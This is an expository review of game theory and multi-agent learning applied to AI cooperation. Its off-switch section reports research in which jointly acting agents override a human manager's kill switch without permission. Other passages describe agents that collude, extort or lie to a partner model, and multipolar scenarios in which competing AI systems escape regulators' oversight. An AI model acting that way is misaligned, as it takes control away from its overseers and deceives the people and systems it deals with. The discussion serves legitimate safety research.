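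In a group of eight hunters, for example, suppose each hunts stag if at least six of the eight did so in the previous round, and hare otherwise, but makes the wrong choice 5 per cent of the time. When all eight mean to hunt stag, at least three errors in one round will switch the group to hare, which happens about once in 170 rounds. Switching back takes at least six errors in one round, which happens about once in 2.5 million rounds. The group therefore spends more than 99.99 per cent of its time hunting hare. If the error rate fell to 2.5 per cent, the group would hunt hare even more of the time, because the switch to hare would become about 7 times rarer and the switch back about 60 times rarer.

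This prediction concerns the very long run. In a group of 100 hunters who follow the same rule but err 5 per cent of the time, abandoning stag takes 26 errors in one round, which happens about once in 370 billion rounds. In practice, a large group that starts with stag will stay with it. The economist Glenn Ellison raised this objection in 1993. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) adds that switches can come much sooner if the population can move through a series of nearby states.

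The prediction also depends on how error rates vary between states. James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved in 1996 that suitable error rates can select any stable state. If the eight hunters erred 1 per cent of the time when they meant to hunt stag but 15 per cent of the time when they meant to hunt hare, they would spend about 80 per cent of their time hunting stag. Error rates could differ in this way if hungry hunters experiment more.

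The outcome also depends on who meets whom. Skyrms describes Ellison's model, in which players on a circle deal only with their neighbours. They also end up mostly hunting hare, but much faster than a population that mixes at random. If everyone instead deals with one central hunter, who changes strategy much less often than the rest, the group spends about half its time hunting stag and half hunting hare. The most hopeful case is Skyrms's work with Robin Pemantle, in which hunters learn whom to hunt with. Stag hunters find one another and prosper. If hunters occasionally copy whoever is doing best, and change partners faster than they change strategies, the hare hunters gradually switch to stag. If they instead choose the best reply to their last partner, the group splits into two classes that never meet.

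### A shared signal instead of a shared objective

A signal from outside can do some of the work that trust does in the stag hunt. The standard example is chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can yield or drive on. These are the payoffs that Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses:

| | Other yields | Other drives on |
|---|---|---|
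| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Drive on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the game of Chicken, each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. If neither randomises, there are two equilibria, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. If both therefore drive straight, they crash. A driver can try to force the other to swerve by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, and Clifton worries that AI systems might race to make such commitments.

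In the third equilibrium, each driver yields with probability 2/3, so they crash one time in nine. Yielding has an expected payoff of (2/3 × 6) + (1/3 × 2) = 14/3, and driving on has an expected payoff of 2/3 × 7, which is also 14/3, so neither driver can gain by changing.

They can do better with a referee who picks one of three plans with equal probability: both yield, only the first driver yields, or only the second does. The referee tells each driver only their own part. A driver told to drive on knows that the other will yield, so obeying gives 7, while yielding would give 6. A driver told to yield knows only that the other is equally likely to yield or drive on, so obeying gives an average of 4, while driving on would give 3.5. Both therefore obey, nobody crashes, and each gets an average of (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

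This is a correlated equilibrium, in which instructions for all the players are drawn together and each player, knowing only its own instruction, does best to follow it if the others follow theirs. The drivers still have separate objectives, and the referee cannot punish anyone.

The scheme works only if each driver's instruction is private, because a driver who learned that the other had also been told to yield would drive on and get 7. Duffy and Feltovich (2010) describe a simple way to keep the instructions private, using three equally likely signals, X, Y and Z. The first driver learns only whether the signal was X, and drives on if it was. The second learns only whether it was Z, and drives on if it was. A public traffic light that favours each driver half the time also prevents crashes, but it gives each driver an average of only 4.5, which is less than 14/3.

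A signal cannot achieve everything a single controller could. A controller who wanted the highest total would make both drivers yield every time, giving each a payoff of 6, but each driver would then have a reason to disobey. With these payoffs, the highest equal payoff a referee can achieve is 5.25 each. A referee cannot help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player told to cooperate always gains by defecting.

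Aumann also proved that players are in a correlated equilibrium, even without a referee, if every player maximises its expected payoff given what it knows, this is common knowledge, and the players' beliefs differ only because they have different information. Each player's private information then takes the place of the referee's instructions. The condition on beliefs is hard for independently trained agents to meet, because they may start from different beliefs about the world.

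### Learning without regret

Agents can also reach something close to a correlated equilibrium by learning. A no-regret learner does about as well over time as the best single action would have done in hindsight. When every player learns this way, the record of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These resemble correlated equilibria, except that each player must decide whether to follow the referee before hearing its instruction, and a player who declines must take one fixed action every time.

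The proof is short and uses an imaginary referee who picks one past round at random and tells each player to repeat what it did then. If a player ignored the referee and always took action A, its average gain would equal its average regret for not having played A throughout. Once every player's average regret is close to zero, no player can gain much by ignoring the referee, which is what the definition requires. With standard methods, average regret shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

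Having no regret in the standard sense is a weak guarantee. Suppose a learner alternates between two actions and earns 2 each round. It could have earned 3 every round by replacing the first action with a third and the second with a fourth, but using either replacement in every round would have averaged only 1.5. The learner therefore has no regret in the standard sense and no reason to change.

*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, by Hart and Mas-Colell, gives a rule that avoids this fault. After each round, a player calculates how much more it would have earned by playing each other action whenever it had played its latest one. It then switches to each better action with a probability proportional to that gain, and otherwise repeats its latest action. If everyone follows this rule, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria.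 Players coordinate through the history of play they have all observed, and each needs to know its own payoffs but not the others'.

However, the frequencies approach a set and may never settle at one point in it. Players can also have no regret at the worse equilibrium. Two hunters who hunt hare every day have no regret, because each would have caught nothing by hunting stag alone.

Hart and Mas-Colell also say that simple rules of this sort cannot guarantee a Nash equilibrium, which is harder to reach. Finding a correlated equilibrium means solving for the probability of each joint outcome. The condition that a player cannot gain by disobeying is a linear inequality in these probabilities, and computers solve systems of linear inequalities quickly. In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently, so the probability of each joint outcome is a product of unknowns rather than a single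 unknown. The average of two Nash equilibria may also fail to be a Nash equilibrium. In chicken, tossing a public coin to choose between the two lopsided equilibria gives a correlated equilibrium, but players choosing independently cannot produce the same pattern.

Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD, the class introduced earlier. Finding the one with the highest total payoff is also intractable in general. These results matter for learning because if a group of learning programs always reached a Nash equilibrium quickly, anyone could find one quickly by running the programs. However, the results concern the hardest games, and many ordinary games, including the road games described earlier, are much easier.

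### Repeated play allows almost anything

Agents that expect to meet again have many more equilibria to choose from. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, trigger players could keep cooperating when the probability of another round was 0.6. Skyrms gives 0.5 as the lowest probability that works. At 0.5, a player expects one more round on average, so the 1 point gained by defecting now equals the 1 point lost later.

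The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. If the players are patient enough, any combination of average payoffs that they could achieve together can arise in some equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Players are patient when future rounds count for nearly as much as the present one, either because the game is likely to continue or because they care about later payoffs. The threat of losing future gains then outweighs any gain from breaking the pattern of play today.

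In the prisoner's dilemma a player can guarantee at least 2 per round by defecting, so the theorem covers every achievable outcome that gives both players more than 2. Some of these outcomes are very unequal. Suppose one player cooperates in every round while the other defects in every third round, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection. The first player averages about 2.33 and the second about 3.33. If the probability of another round is 0.9, neither gains by departing from the pattern. The exploited player accepts this because permanent defection would be worse. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

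An equilibrium can also be good for the players and bad for everyone else, as when sellers keep prices high because each fears a price war. Longer relationships make cooperation possible, but not necessarily likely. Cooperation also depends on the players not knowing when the relationship will end. If both know which round is the last, they will defect in it. Cooperating in the round before can't change that, so they will defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

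### Off switches for more than one agent

The choice of equilibrium can also determine whether people keep control of a group of agents. An agent is corrigible if it allows humans to oversee and correct it. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents can be corrigible individually but not as a group.

In a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent can act at once, wait for a human to approve or block the action, or switch itself off. It wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once yields an average of 2, and switching off yields 0. Waiting yields an average of 6 if the human always judges correctly, because the human will block the action whenever it would do harm. The agent's uncertainty therefore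 gives it a reason to defer to the human.

Human error makes waiting for approval less attractive. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, the human is more likely to approve better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. If the agent's beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits when μ is within σ²/(2β) of zero, where β measures how error-prone the human is. With σ and β both equal to 1, the agent waits if the action's expected value is between −0.5 and 0.5. Above 0.5, it acts on its own judgement instead of the human's.

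Now consider a firm with two possible advertising campaigns, each controlled by a different agent, and one marketing manager with a kill switch that the agents can override. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the result is 40 per cent of the first campaign's value plus 60 per cent of the second's. With the other agent switched off, each prefers to wait, since waiting is worth 0.49 and acting 0.48. When both agents are active, their expected payoffs are:

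| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 expects a payoff of 0.39 and agent 2 expects 0.40, but agent 1 can raise its own to 0.41 by launching its campaign without permission. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, which gives it 0.10 instead of 0.03. Both launching is the only equilibrium in which neither randomises, although both would prefer that both waited. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money, and launching its own campaign removes that option.

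Both agents receive the firm's actual profit, so they share a reward and differ only in their beliefs. Each knows what the other believes, yet neither revises its own forecast. Agents with the common starting beliefs that Aumann assumes could not keep disagreeing like this. The problem can also arise without disagreement. Suppose running both campaigns earns the sum of their values plus a bonus of 0.15, and both agents expect each campaign to be worth 0.4. Either agent would wait if the other were off. But if the other acts, its own campaign adds 0.55, which is above the threshold, so both acting is an equilibrium even though the agents agree about everything.

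Agrawal and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the joint value is exactly the sum of the separate values. The other agent's action then adds the same amount to the value of each of an agent's options, so it cannot affect the choice between them. If the manager never erred, the reason to act early would also disappear, because waiting would only give the manager more options to choose well from.

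An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues used a different example, in which two countries' AI systems respond to a threat to undersea cables. Each system gets 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act at once. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Like the stag hunt, this game has a good and a bad equilibrium, and the paper classes the pair of systems as incorrigible because the bad one exists. But a system should wait if it thinks the other will wait with probability at least 1/3, so waiting together is the risk-dominant equilibrium as well as the better one. Random errors would therefore favour the good outcome, which makes this example less alarming than the advertising one.

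The main model has one overseer and agents that choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and do not learn from each other. If one agent moved first, it could show the others that it was willing to wait. Messages might let a group agree to wait, but agents could also use them to mislead. Agents with several overseers would probably be harder to control, because the overseers might disagree.

### Which equilibrium real agents reach

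These results describe outcomes that could last once agents expect them of one another, but explain much less about where those expectations come from. Aumann points out that a player has reason to play its part in a Nash equilibrium only if it expects the others to play theirs, and the others have reason to play theirs only if they expect that player to play its part. He finds this reasoning consistent but hardly compelling, even when there is only one equilibrium.

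People do not always follow the long-run prediction either. Skyrms notes that experimental subjects sometimes hunt stag even when it is risky, and concludes that the theory needs to be richer. AI agents may fit the models even less well. Clifton warns that systems with humans in the loop, or opaque ones trained by evolutionary methods, may follow many rules of thumb that are hard to describe with a utility function. Such agents might never reach an equilibrium. If they do, which one they reach could depend on habits from training that the payoff table leaves out, so researchers have to observe the agents interacting to find out.

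## Arguments for planning around many systems or around one

An agent usually forms its habits in training, before it meets the people and systems it will deal with. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that standard training teaches the wrong habits. Solipsism is the idea that only one's own mind exists, and they use the word for AI built as though nothing would react to it. The main opposing view is that a single well-designed system with no rivals would be safer than many systems that have to cooperate.

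### A world that reacts

The argument starts from three assumptions that Trivedi and colleagues find in ordinary machine learning. Developers assume that the source of the data is independent of what the system does, that the world after release will resemble the training data, and that other agents are part of the environment and can be predicted like the weather. A language model learns from a fixed body of text and then from a fixed model of what people prefer, and its developers score it on fixed tests. None of these adapts to the system as people and rival systems do.

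Once a system is released, others change their behavior in response. In the paper's invented example, three competing reservation systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing software raises prices to match the apparent demand. Restaurants end up fully booked but with empty tables, although each system did well by its own objective.

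They argue that exploiting past regularities therefore undermines itself. Phantom bookings work only while restaurants take bookings at face value, and the more a system relies on them, the more reason restaurants have to stop doing so. Suppose a bolder booking policy would win 5 extra tables if restaurants behaved as they did last year, but their reaction costs 8. Training on last year's data would show a gain of 5 tables, but the policy would actually lose 3. Trivedi and colleagues call a policy self-undermining when the change that most improves its training score makes its real performance worse.

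The paper proves that this happens under certain conditions. The others must respond with their best replies, and those replies must shift smoothly as the policy changes. The pattern that the policy exploits must hold only while the others don't change their behavior, and their reactions must be strong and must hurt the system. The proof does not show how often reactions are strong or harmful. Search engines are a good example, because ranking pages by their links gave spammers a reason to manufacture links, which made the rankings worse. The paper also counts satellite navigation as an example, because people who rely on it have a weaker sense of direction. That may be a real harm, but it doesn't make the system's routes worse, so it doesn't meet the paper's condition that the reactions hurt the system.

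The last premise is that a group can usually settle into several equilibria, some much better than others. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which a society reaches good equilibria and avoids bad ones. This process can include competition, and no agent can carry it out alone, so they argue that cooperation is not a task a system could learn to solve. They conclude that a system that excels at every fixed task is still unlikely to be cooperative. Releasing it could tip society into a worse equilibrium even if the system does nothing its designers would object to.

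If cooperation is defined as a group process, no individual skill can amount to it. Skills such as bargaining or keeping promises could still make the process go better, but whether training on fixed tasks produces those skills is an empirical question.

### Would better prediction be enough?

Trivedi and colleagues think it would not be enough for a capable system to predict how others will react and allow for it. They give two reasons and consider either one sufficient.

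One argument for planning around many systems is that a single system could not know enough to make the predictions it would need. No historical data describe a world that already contains it. People may react to its predictions, and there are too many possible combinations of human beliefs, institutional rules and rival algorithms to model. If it models an opponent who is also modelling it, the regress is endless, so it has to stop at some point and treat someone as if they did not react.

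Research on performative prediction, where a forecast changes what it forecasts, shows that the regress sometimes ends. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose 70 per cent of a group of borrowers default when the bank forecasts 50 per cent, and each 10 points added to the forecast raises the default rate by 2 points. If the bank learns from those defaults, it forecasts 70 per cent, and 74 per cent default. It retrains and forecasts 74 per cent, and 74.8 per cent default. The forecasts approach 75 per cent, where the forecast matches the default rate.

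| Forecast | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (from old data) | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83.3% (best) | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The forecast of 75 per cent is performatively stable, meaning it is the best forecast for the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. But the bank can lower its average error by forecasting 83.3 per cent. Although that forecast is too high, it pushes more borrowers into default, which makes the group's behaviour easier to predict.

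Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the measure of error is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Otherwise, a stable model may not exist. If an event happens only when its forecast probability is below one half, retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever, much as drivers might all switch roads after the same traffic report.

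A stable model can also be much worse than in the bank's case. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model is the worst one. In a simple version, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the world responds with z = 0.75θ, and the loss to be minimised is θ²/2 − θz. Retraining treats z as fixed and so sets θ equal to it. Starting from 1, θ becomes 0.75, then about 0.56, and approaches 0. With the response included, the loss is −0.25θ², so retraining raises it from −0.25 to 0, its highest possible value.

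A learner can avoid this by first estimating how the world responds to a model, then choosing the model that does best after the world responds to it. Miller and colleagues prove that this works for one class of problems. The self-undermining argument doesn't apply to such a learner, because it improves its real performance directly instead of its score on old data. Perdomo and colleagues show that when people adapt to an institution's rule, as loan applicants do, the best model is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits first and the others respond.

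This escape requires the world to respond to the same model in the same way every time. People may respond differently as they learn, and so may rivals as they retrain their own models. For example, several navigation apps jointly shape the traffic that each tries to predict. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that if every such predictor uses a no-regret method, their joint behaviour over time is stable on average. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this kind of stability from a Nash equilibrium, in which each predictor also accounts for its own effect on the data. Neither stability nor a Nash equilibrium guarantees a good outcome for the group.

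Better prediction alone may not solve the problem, because it can make an agent more effective without making it more cooperative. The forecast that is most accurate for the bank still harms the borrowers. Similarly, reservation systems face a prisoner's dilemma if phantom bookings help each system's user whatever the other systems do, and a system that predicted the whole evening correctly would still make them.

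### What people will accept

Trivedi and colleagues' other reason would apply even to a system that could predict perfectly. Open societies expect important decisions to follow public procedures in which the people affected can offer information, demand reasons and object. A system that imposes a solution bypasses those procedures, even if the solution is correct. It may also change what people want, so that it is partly satisfying preferences it created.

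The paper draws on earlier work by Joel Leibo, one of its authors, and colleagues, who hold that societies live with lasting disagreement about values. On this view, giving a machine a single objective settles questions that a democracy deliberately leaves open. Harsanyi's theorem also leaves these questions open, because it does not set the weights.

Trivedi and colleagues treat legitimacy as a limit on what can work, because people who reject an arrangement resist it, get around it or withdraw. This is plausible for a hiring tool or a tax system, but less so for a system that nobody can resist, or one so persuasive that nobody wants to. In those cases, the argument still gives a moral reason not to impose a solution, but no longer a reason to expect the solution to fail. The objection about legitimacy also applies to groups of systems, because nobody votes on the prices that competing pricing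 programs settle on.

### The case for one system

The phantom bookings would disappear if one system handled every reservation in the city, since it would gain nothing by competing with itself. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, makes the same kind of argument for the whole world. A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Any of these could stop arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off.

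The theory supports much of the case for planning around one system. A single system could avoid the worse equilibrium in Hi-lo and the inefficient one in Pigou's two-road example. It would also have no other system to collude or deadlock with. Oversight should be easier too, because there is one system to inspect and one off switch. In Agrawal and colleagues' advertising example, the agents stop waiting for approval only because there are two of them.

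Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a way that many AI systems could go wrong together. Companies adopt software that automates management because companies without it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and regulators lose track of them. Eventually they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of being bypassed, but it ends the same way. Competitive pressure causes the outcome in each version, so correcting one company's AI would change little.

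One weak point in the story is that a company whose AI served its shareholders' interests would presumably not destroy the air they breathe. For the story to happen, either some of the systems must fail to serve their owners, which is the ordinary alignment problem, or all the companies must see the danger but fail to agree on a way to stop. In the second case, AI systems that were better at bargaining might find an agreement.

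Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition could keep producing systems that serve people badly. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will tend to perform better, and companies will copy what succeeds. Careful developers cannot prevent this alone if others build less careful agents. A singleton could prevent it by changing which traits competition rewards, and Bostrom also lists this as an advantage.

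This is a strong case for some authority over powerful AI systems, but Bostrom acknowledges the dangers. If a singleton goes bad, so does the whole civilisation. Today a badly run state may lose ground to its rivals, its people may emigrate, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. A bad singleton would face none of these outside checks and might last forever. Creating one could also be dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home, and questions the assumption that China would not start a preventive war to stop it.

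### The reply and its limits

Trivedi and colleagues concede that groups of systems can race, collude or deadlock. But they reject the comparison between one well-aligned system and a poorly understood group of systems. In practice, they say, the single system would also operate among people, institutions and other algorithms, so its designers can either prepare for those interactions or discover them after release. A single system is also a single point of failure, because if its alignment is slightly wrong, no other system is there to detect the error or compensate for it. They add that societies already have tools for governing many actors, such as regulation and reputation.

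The reply works against a company's expectation that its model will be the only one that matters. It works less well against Bostrom's singleton, which by definition could prevent challenges to its power. People would still react to a singleton, but it would have far more control over the consequences. The reply also doesn't show that many systems would be safer. Redundancy helps only if the systems fail for different reasons, and systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

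Their main argument is also about how developers train AI, not how many systems there are. A company could train and test one system among partners that adapt to it, as Trivedi and colleagues recommend. That system would not be solipsistic, even if it later became the only powerful one. A thousand systems trained on fixed data would all be solipsistic.

Bostrom allows a singleton to contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. It could even arise from a moral code whose followers favour one another, so that outsiders find it in their interest to join. Some defenders of plural AI could accept such a singleton, because its agents could keep separate objectives while a common authority stopped them from ruining one another.

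### Institutions, diversity and displaced goals

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that alignment should come mainly from institutions. Today, people usually rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. The authors compare this to a parent correcting a child and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They use the example of a courtroom, which depends more on the defined roles of judge, attorney and jury than on the virtue of the people in them. Similarly, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm, and other systems might check the department's AI.

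Giving agents different roles would not remove the need to align individual systems. An auditing agent must have the goal of finding faults, or at least benefit from finding them, and it could collude with the system it audits. Roles help most when the agents have different information and weaknesses, and copies of one model may lack these differences.

Evans and colleagues also argue that intelligence is social by nature. They report that some reasoning models, when trained only to give correct answers, began to produce internal debates between different perspectives, and that encouraging these debates made the models more accurate. This is evidence that debate is useful, but not that separate objectives are, because the debates arose inside single models with one reward.

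The case for diversity in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) has a similar limit. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that diverse teams of AI agents will make deeper discoveries than one superintelligent agent, because they explore more possibilities and don't settle on an answer too soon. Their best example is peptic ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and most researchers turned to stomach acid. A few kept studying bacteria, and by 1984 there was decisive evidence that they were right. Singer and Garzino Demo also cite a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page that a varied group can be expected to outperform a group of the best individual experts on a sufficiently hard problem.

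These are reasons to use a variety of methods. In the theorem, the agents all work on the same problem. Similarly, a single funding agency that wanted only to cure ulcers would have had good reason to pay for both lines of research. Separate objectives may help keep unpopular ideas alive, because a researcher who wants to be proved right has a reason to persist. But a designer could also get variety by giving different methods or information to agents that share a reward.

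Hendrycks is less optimistic about groups, arguing that a goal can get lost in a system of many agents even if it was specified correctly at the start. For example, one US government agency once ran a campaign urging people to eat more cheese while another urged them to eat less saturated fat. An AI that delegates work to other AIs could have the same problem, because each subagent may protect its own position or pursue an imperfect version of the goal. This problem also weakens the case for a single system, because a system that delegates on a large scale becomes a group internally.

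Hendrycks nevertheless proposes a "Leviathan" as a defence, a coalition of people and AI agents with different goals that could band together against any agent that tries to dominate. He thinks such a coalition could plausibly be less risky than one powerful AI, but warns that its members might collude against humans.

### What the dispute depends on

Trivedi and colleagues expect more capable agents to keep failing with partners that adapt, unless training changes. They cite experiments published in 2025 in which language models retaliated unforgivingly in some repeated games and failed to coordinate in others. Those experiments used older models such as GPT-4. If newer models trained in the usual way do much better with unfamiliar partners, the argument is much weaker.

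The outcome also depends on how strongly people react. In the bank example, retraining soon makes the forecast accurate because the true default rate moves only a fifth as far as the forecast. Stronger reactions could keep a system from settling, and the self-undermining argument applies only if the reactions also hurt the system. Researchers would have to measure the strength and effect of reactions separately for traffic, lending, hiring and so on.

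Experiments can also partly test whether one system is easier to oversee. Researchers can give the same work to a coordinator and to a team of peers, then compare group welfare and how many errors a human overseer catches. A fair test would give both the same information, because otherwise the coordinator might do better only because it knew more. The test would also have to show whether team members make different mistakes, since the argument from redundancy depends on that.

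Institutions for AI agents would have to adapt as fast as the agents change. Trivedi and colleagues note that AI developers can change a system in days, while laws and social norms take months or years to adjust. They also note that many human institutions took centuries to become stable.

The choice between planning around one system and planning around many may also depend on how unevenly ability is distributed among systems. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) contrasts researchers who see intelligence as one general capacity with those who see it as many abilities suited to different settings. If the first group is right, one system could pull so far ahead that Hendrycks's coalition could not restrain it, because the coalition works only if the other agents combined are stronger than the one they are restraining.

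## Training experiments: shared reward, individual reward and unfamiliar partners

*A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between shared and individual rewards that difference rewards are meant to avoid. Agents can't tell from a shared reward whose action earned it. Individual rewards are easier to learn from, but they create games with many poor equilibria. Training experiments can show which equilibrium learning agents reach and whether they still cooperate when their partner changes.

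### Early experiments with apples and wolves

The modern experiments began in 2017 and 2018 with small neural networks in simple video games. These results are old, but later methods build on them.

Cooperating is a single move in a payoff table, but Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that it usually takes a whole course of action, which an agent has to learn. They defined a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game in which some policies count as cooperative and others as defecting, and the long-run payoffs from pairing them form a social dilemma.

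In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Either can fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival for a while. Hitting the rival earns no points, but removing it leaves all the apples to the shooter. Each agent learned from its own reward and treated the other as part of the environment. The agents learned to shoot often when apples grew back slowly, and mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are close by when one of them catches it.

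Leibo and colleagues calculated payoff tables for both games by pairing the trained policies, and found prisoner's dilemmas in each. Yet larger neural networks led to more defection in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The larger networks were better able to learn the harder behaviour, which in Gathering was aiming a beam at a moving rival rather than picking apples, and in Wolfpack was hunting together rather than alone. More capable agents may therefore be more or less cooperative, depending on whether cooperating or defecting takes more skill.

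### Learning that allows for a partner's learning

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method, LOLA, that takes account of the fact that the partner is learning too. A naive learner adjusts its policy as if its partner's policy were fixed. If V₁ is agent 1's expected reward and θ₁ and θ₂ are the two policies, each step changes θ₁ by δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁, where δ is the step size. A LOLA agent instead considers its reward after the partner has taken one naive learning step of size η. This adds a second term to the update:

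δη × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The first bracket measures how much agent 1 gains from a change in the partner's policy, and the second measures how much agent 1's policy affects the direction in which the partner learns.

Suppose a partner can do a favour that lowers its own reward by 1 and raises the agent's by 3, and the agent can then return the favour, with the same loss to itself and gain to the partner. The partner does favours with probability 0.5, and the agent returns them with probability 0.2. A naive agent will return fewer, since returning a favour only lowers its own reward. The partner loses 1 with each favour and gets back an average of 0.6, so it will do fewer too, and cooperation dies out.

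With LOLA, the naive part of the agent's update is still −0.5. The first bracket is 2.8 and the second is 3, so with η = 0.1 the extra term is 0.84. The total is +0.34, so the agent returns more favours. Once it returns more than one in three, the partner gains from doing more favours. If the partner keeps learning naively and the steps are small, the two settle where the agent returns exactly one favour in three. The partner then only breaks even, and the agent keeps all the gains from cooperating.

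When both agents use LOLA, the gains are shared. Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. In 50 training runs, naive learners averaged −1.98 and LOLA agents −1.06. LOLA agents played tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, 81 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for naive learners. A further experiment paired the two learning rules:

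| | Partner learns naively | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent learns naively** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **Agent uses LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

An agent does better with LOLA whichever rule its partner uses, so two selfish designers would both choose it. But the basic method needs the partner's parameters (the numbers that define its policy), which a rival company would be unlikely to provide. In a game where agents can take coins of their own colour or harm the other by taking its coins, LOLA agents took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. This fell to about 60 per cent when they had to estimate the partner's policy from its behaviour. Another flaw, described in *COLA* (2022), is that each LOLA agent assumes its partner learns naively, which is false when both use LOLA.

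### Recent successors

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that agents learned to cooperate with each other without being designed to account for their partners' learning. The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, each learning from its own reward. Half the games were against another learning agent, and half were against simple programs that cooperated with randomly chosen probabilities, depending on what happened in the previous round. The agents had to work out from play which kind of partner they had. When the researchers removed the simple programs or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents learned to defect. These results held across ten training runs.

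Agents that trained against varied programs learned to adapt to a partner within a single game. This made them vulnerable to extortion. A new agent that trained against a frozen copy of one learned to push it to cooperate while taking a larger share of the reward. But when two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. The cooperation came from the agents' attempts to exploit each other, and it depends on both being able to do so. The evidence comes from small networks in one game.

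In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models from several families with ordinary reinforcement learning on individual rewards. The models became greedy in all three games tested, even though language models learn some human norms before such training. In one game, two players divide ten coins each round. Privately dealt rock-paper-scissors hands determine which player values each coin at 10 and which at 1. The players exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to take. If the coins always go to the player who values them more, each player averages 50 per round. If both always ask for everything, they split the coins evenly and each averages 27.5.

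| Training | Average reward with the same kind of agent | Average reward against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the summed reward did best with each other and worst against a greedy agent. Advantage Alignment is related to LOLA but takes less computation. It encourages an agent to help its partner when the agent has been doing well, and to do the opposite when the agent has been doing badly. Agents trained with it cooperated less with each other than the summed-reward agents did, but were much harder to exploit. Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to get as much as possible from a fixed partner. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agents learned to cooperate. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger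 model set to use little reasoning, the new agent learned to lie about which hand had won.

Advantage Alignment is still unreliable. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo, failed. Training also requires information about the partner's rewards, although the finished agent doesn't need it. Agents that can influence their partners can also use that skill to exploit them. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) studies language-model agents that steer a partner's learning towards cooperation and others that steer it so that they can exploit the partner.

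### When a shared reward makes the difference

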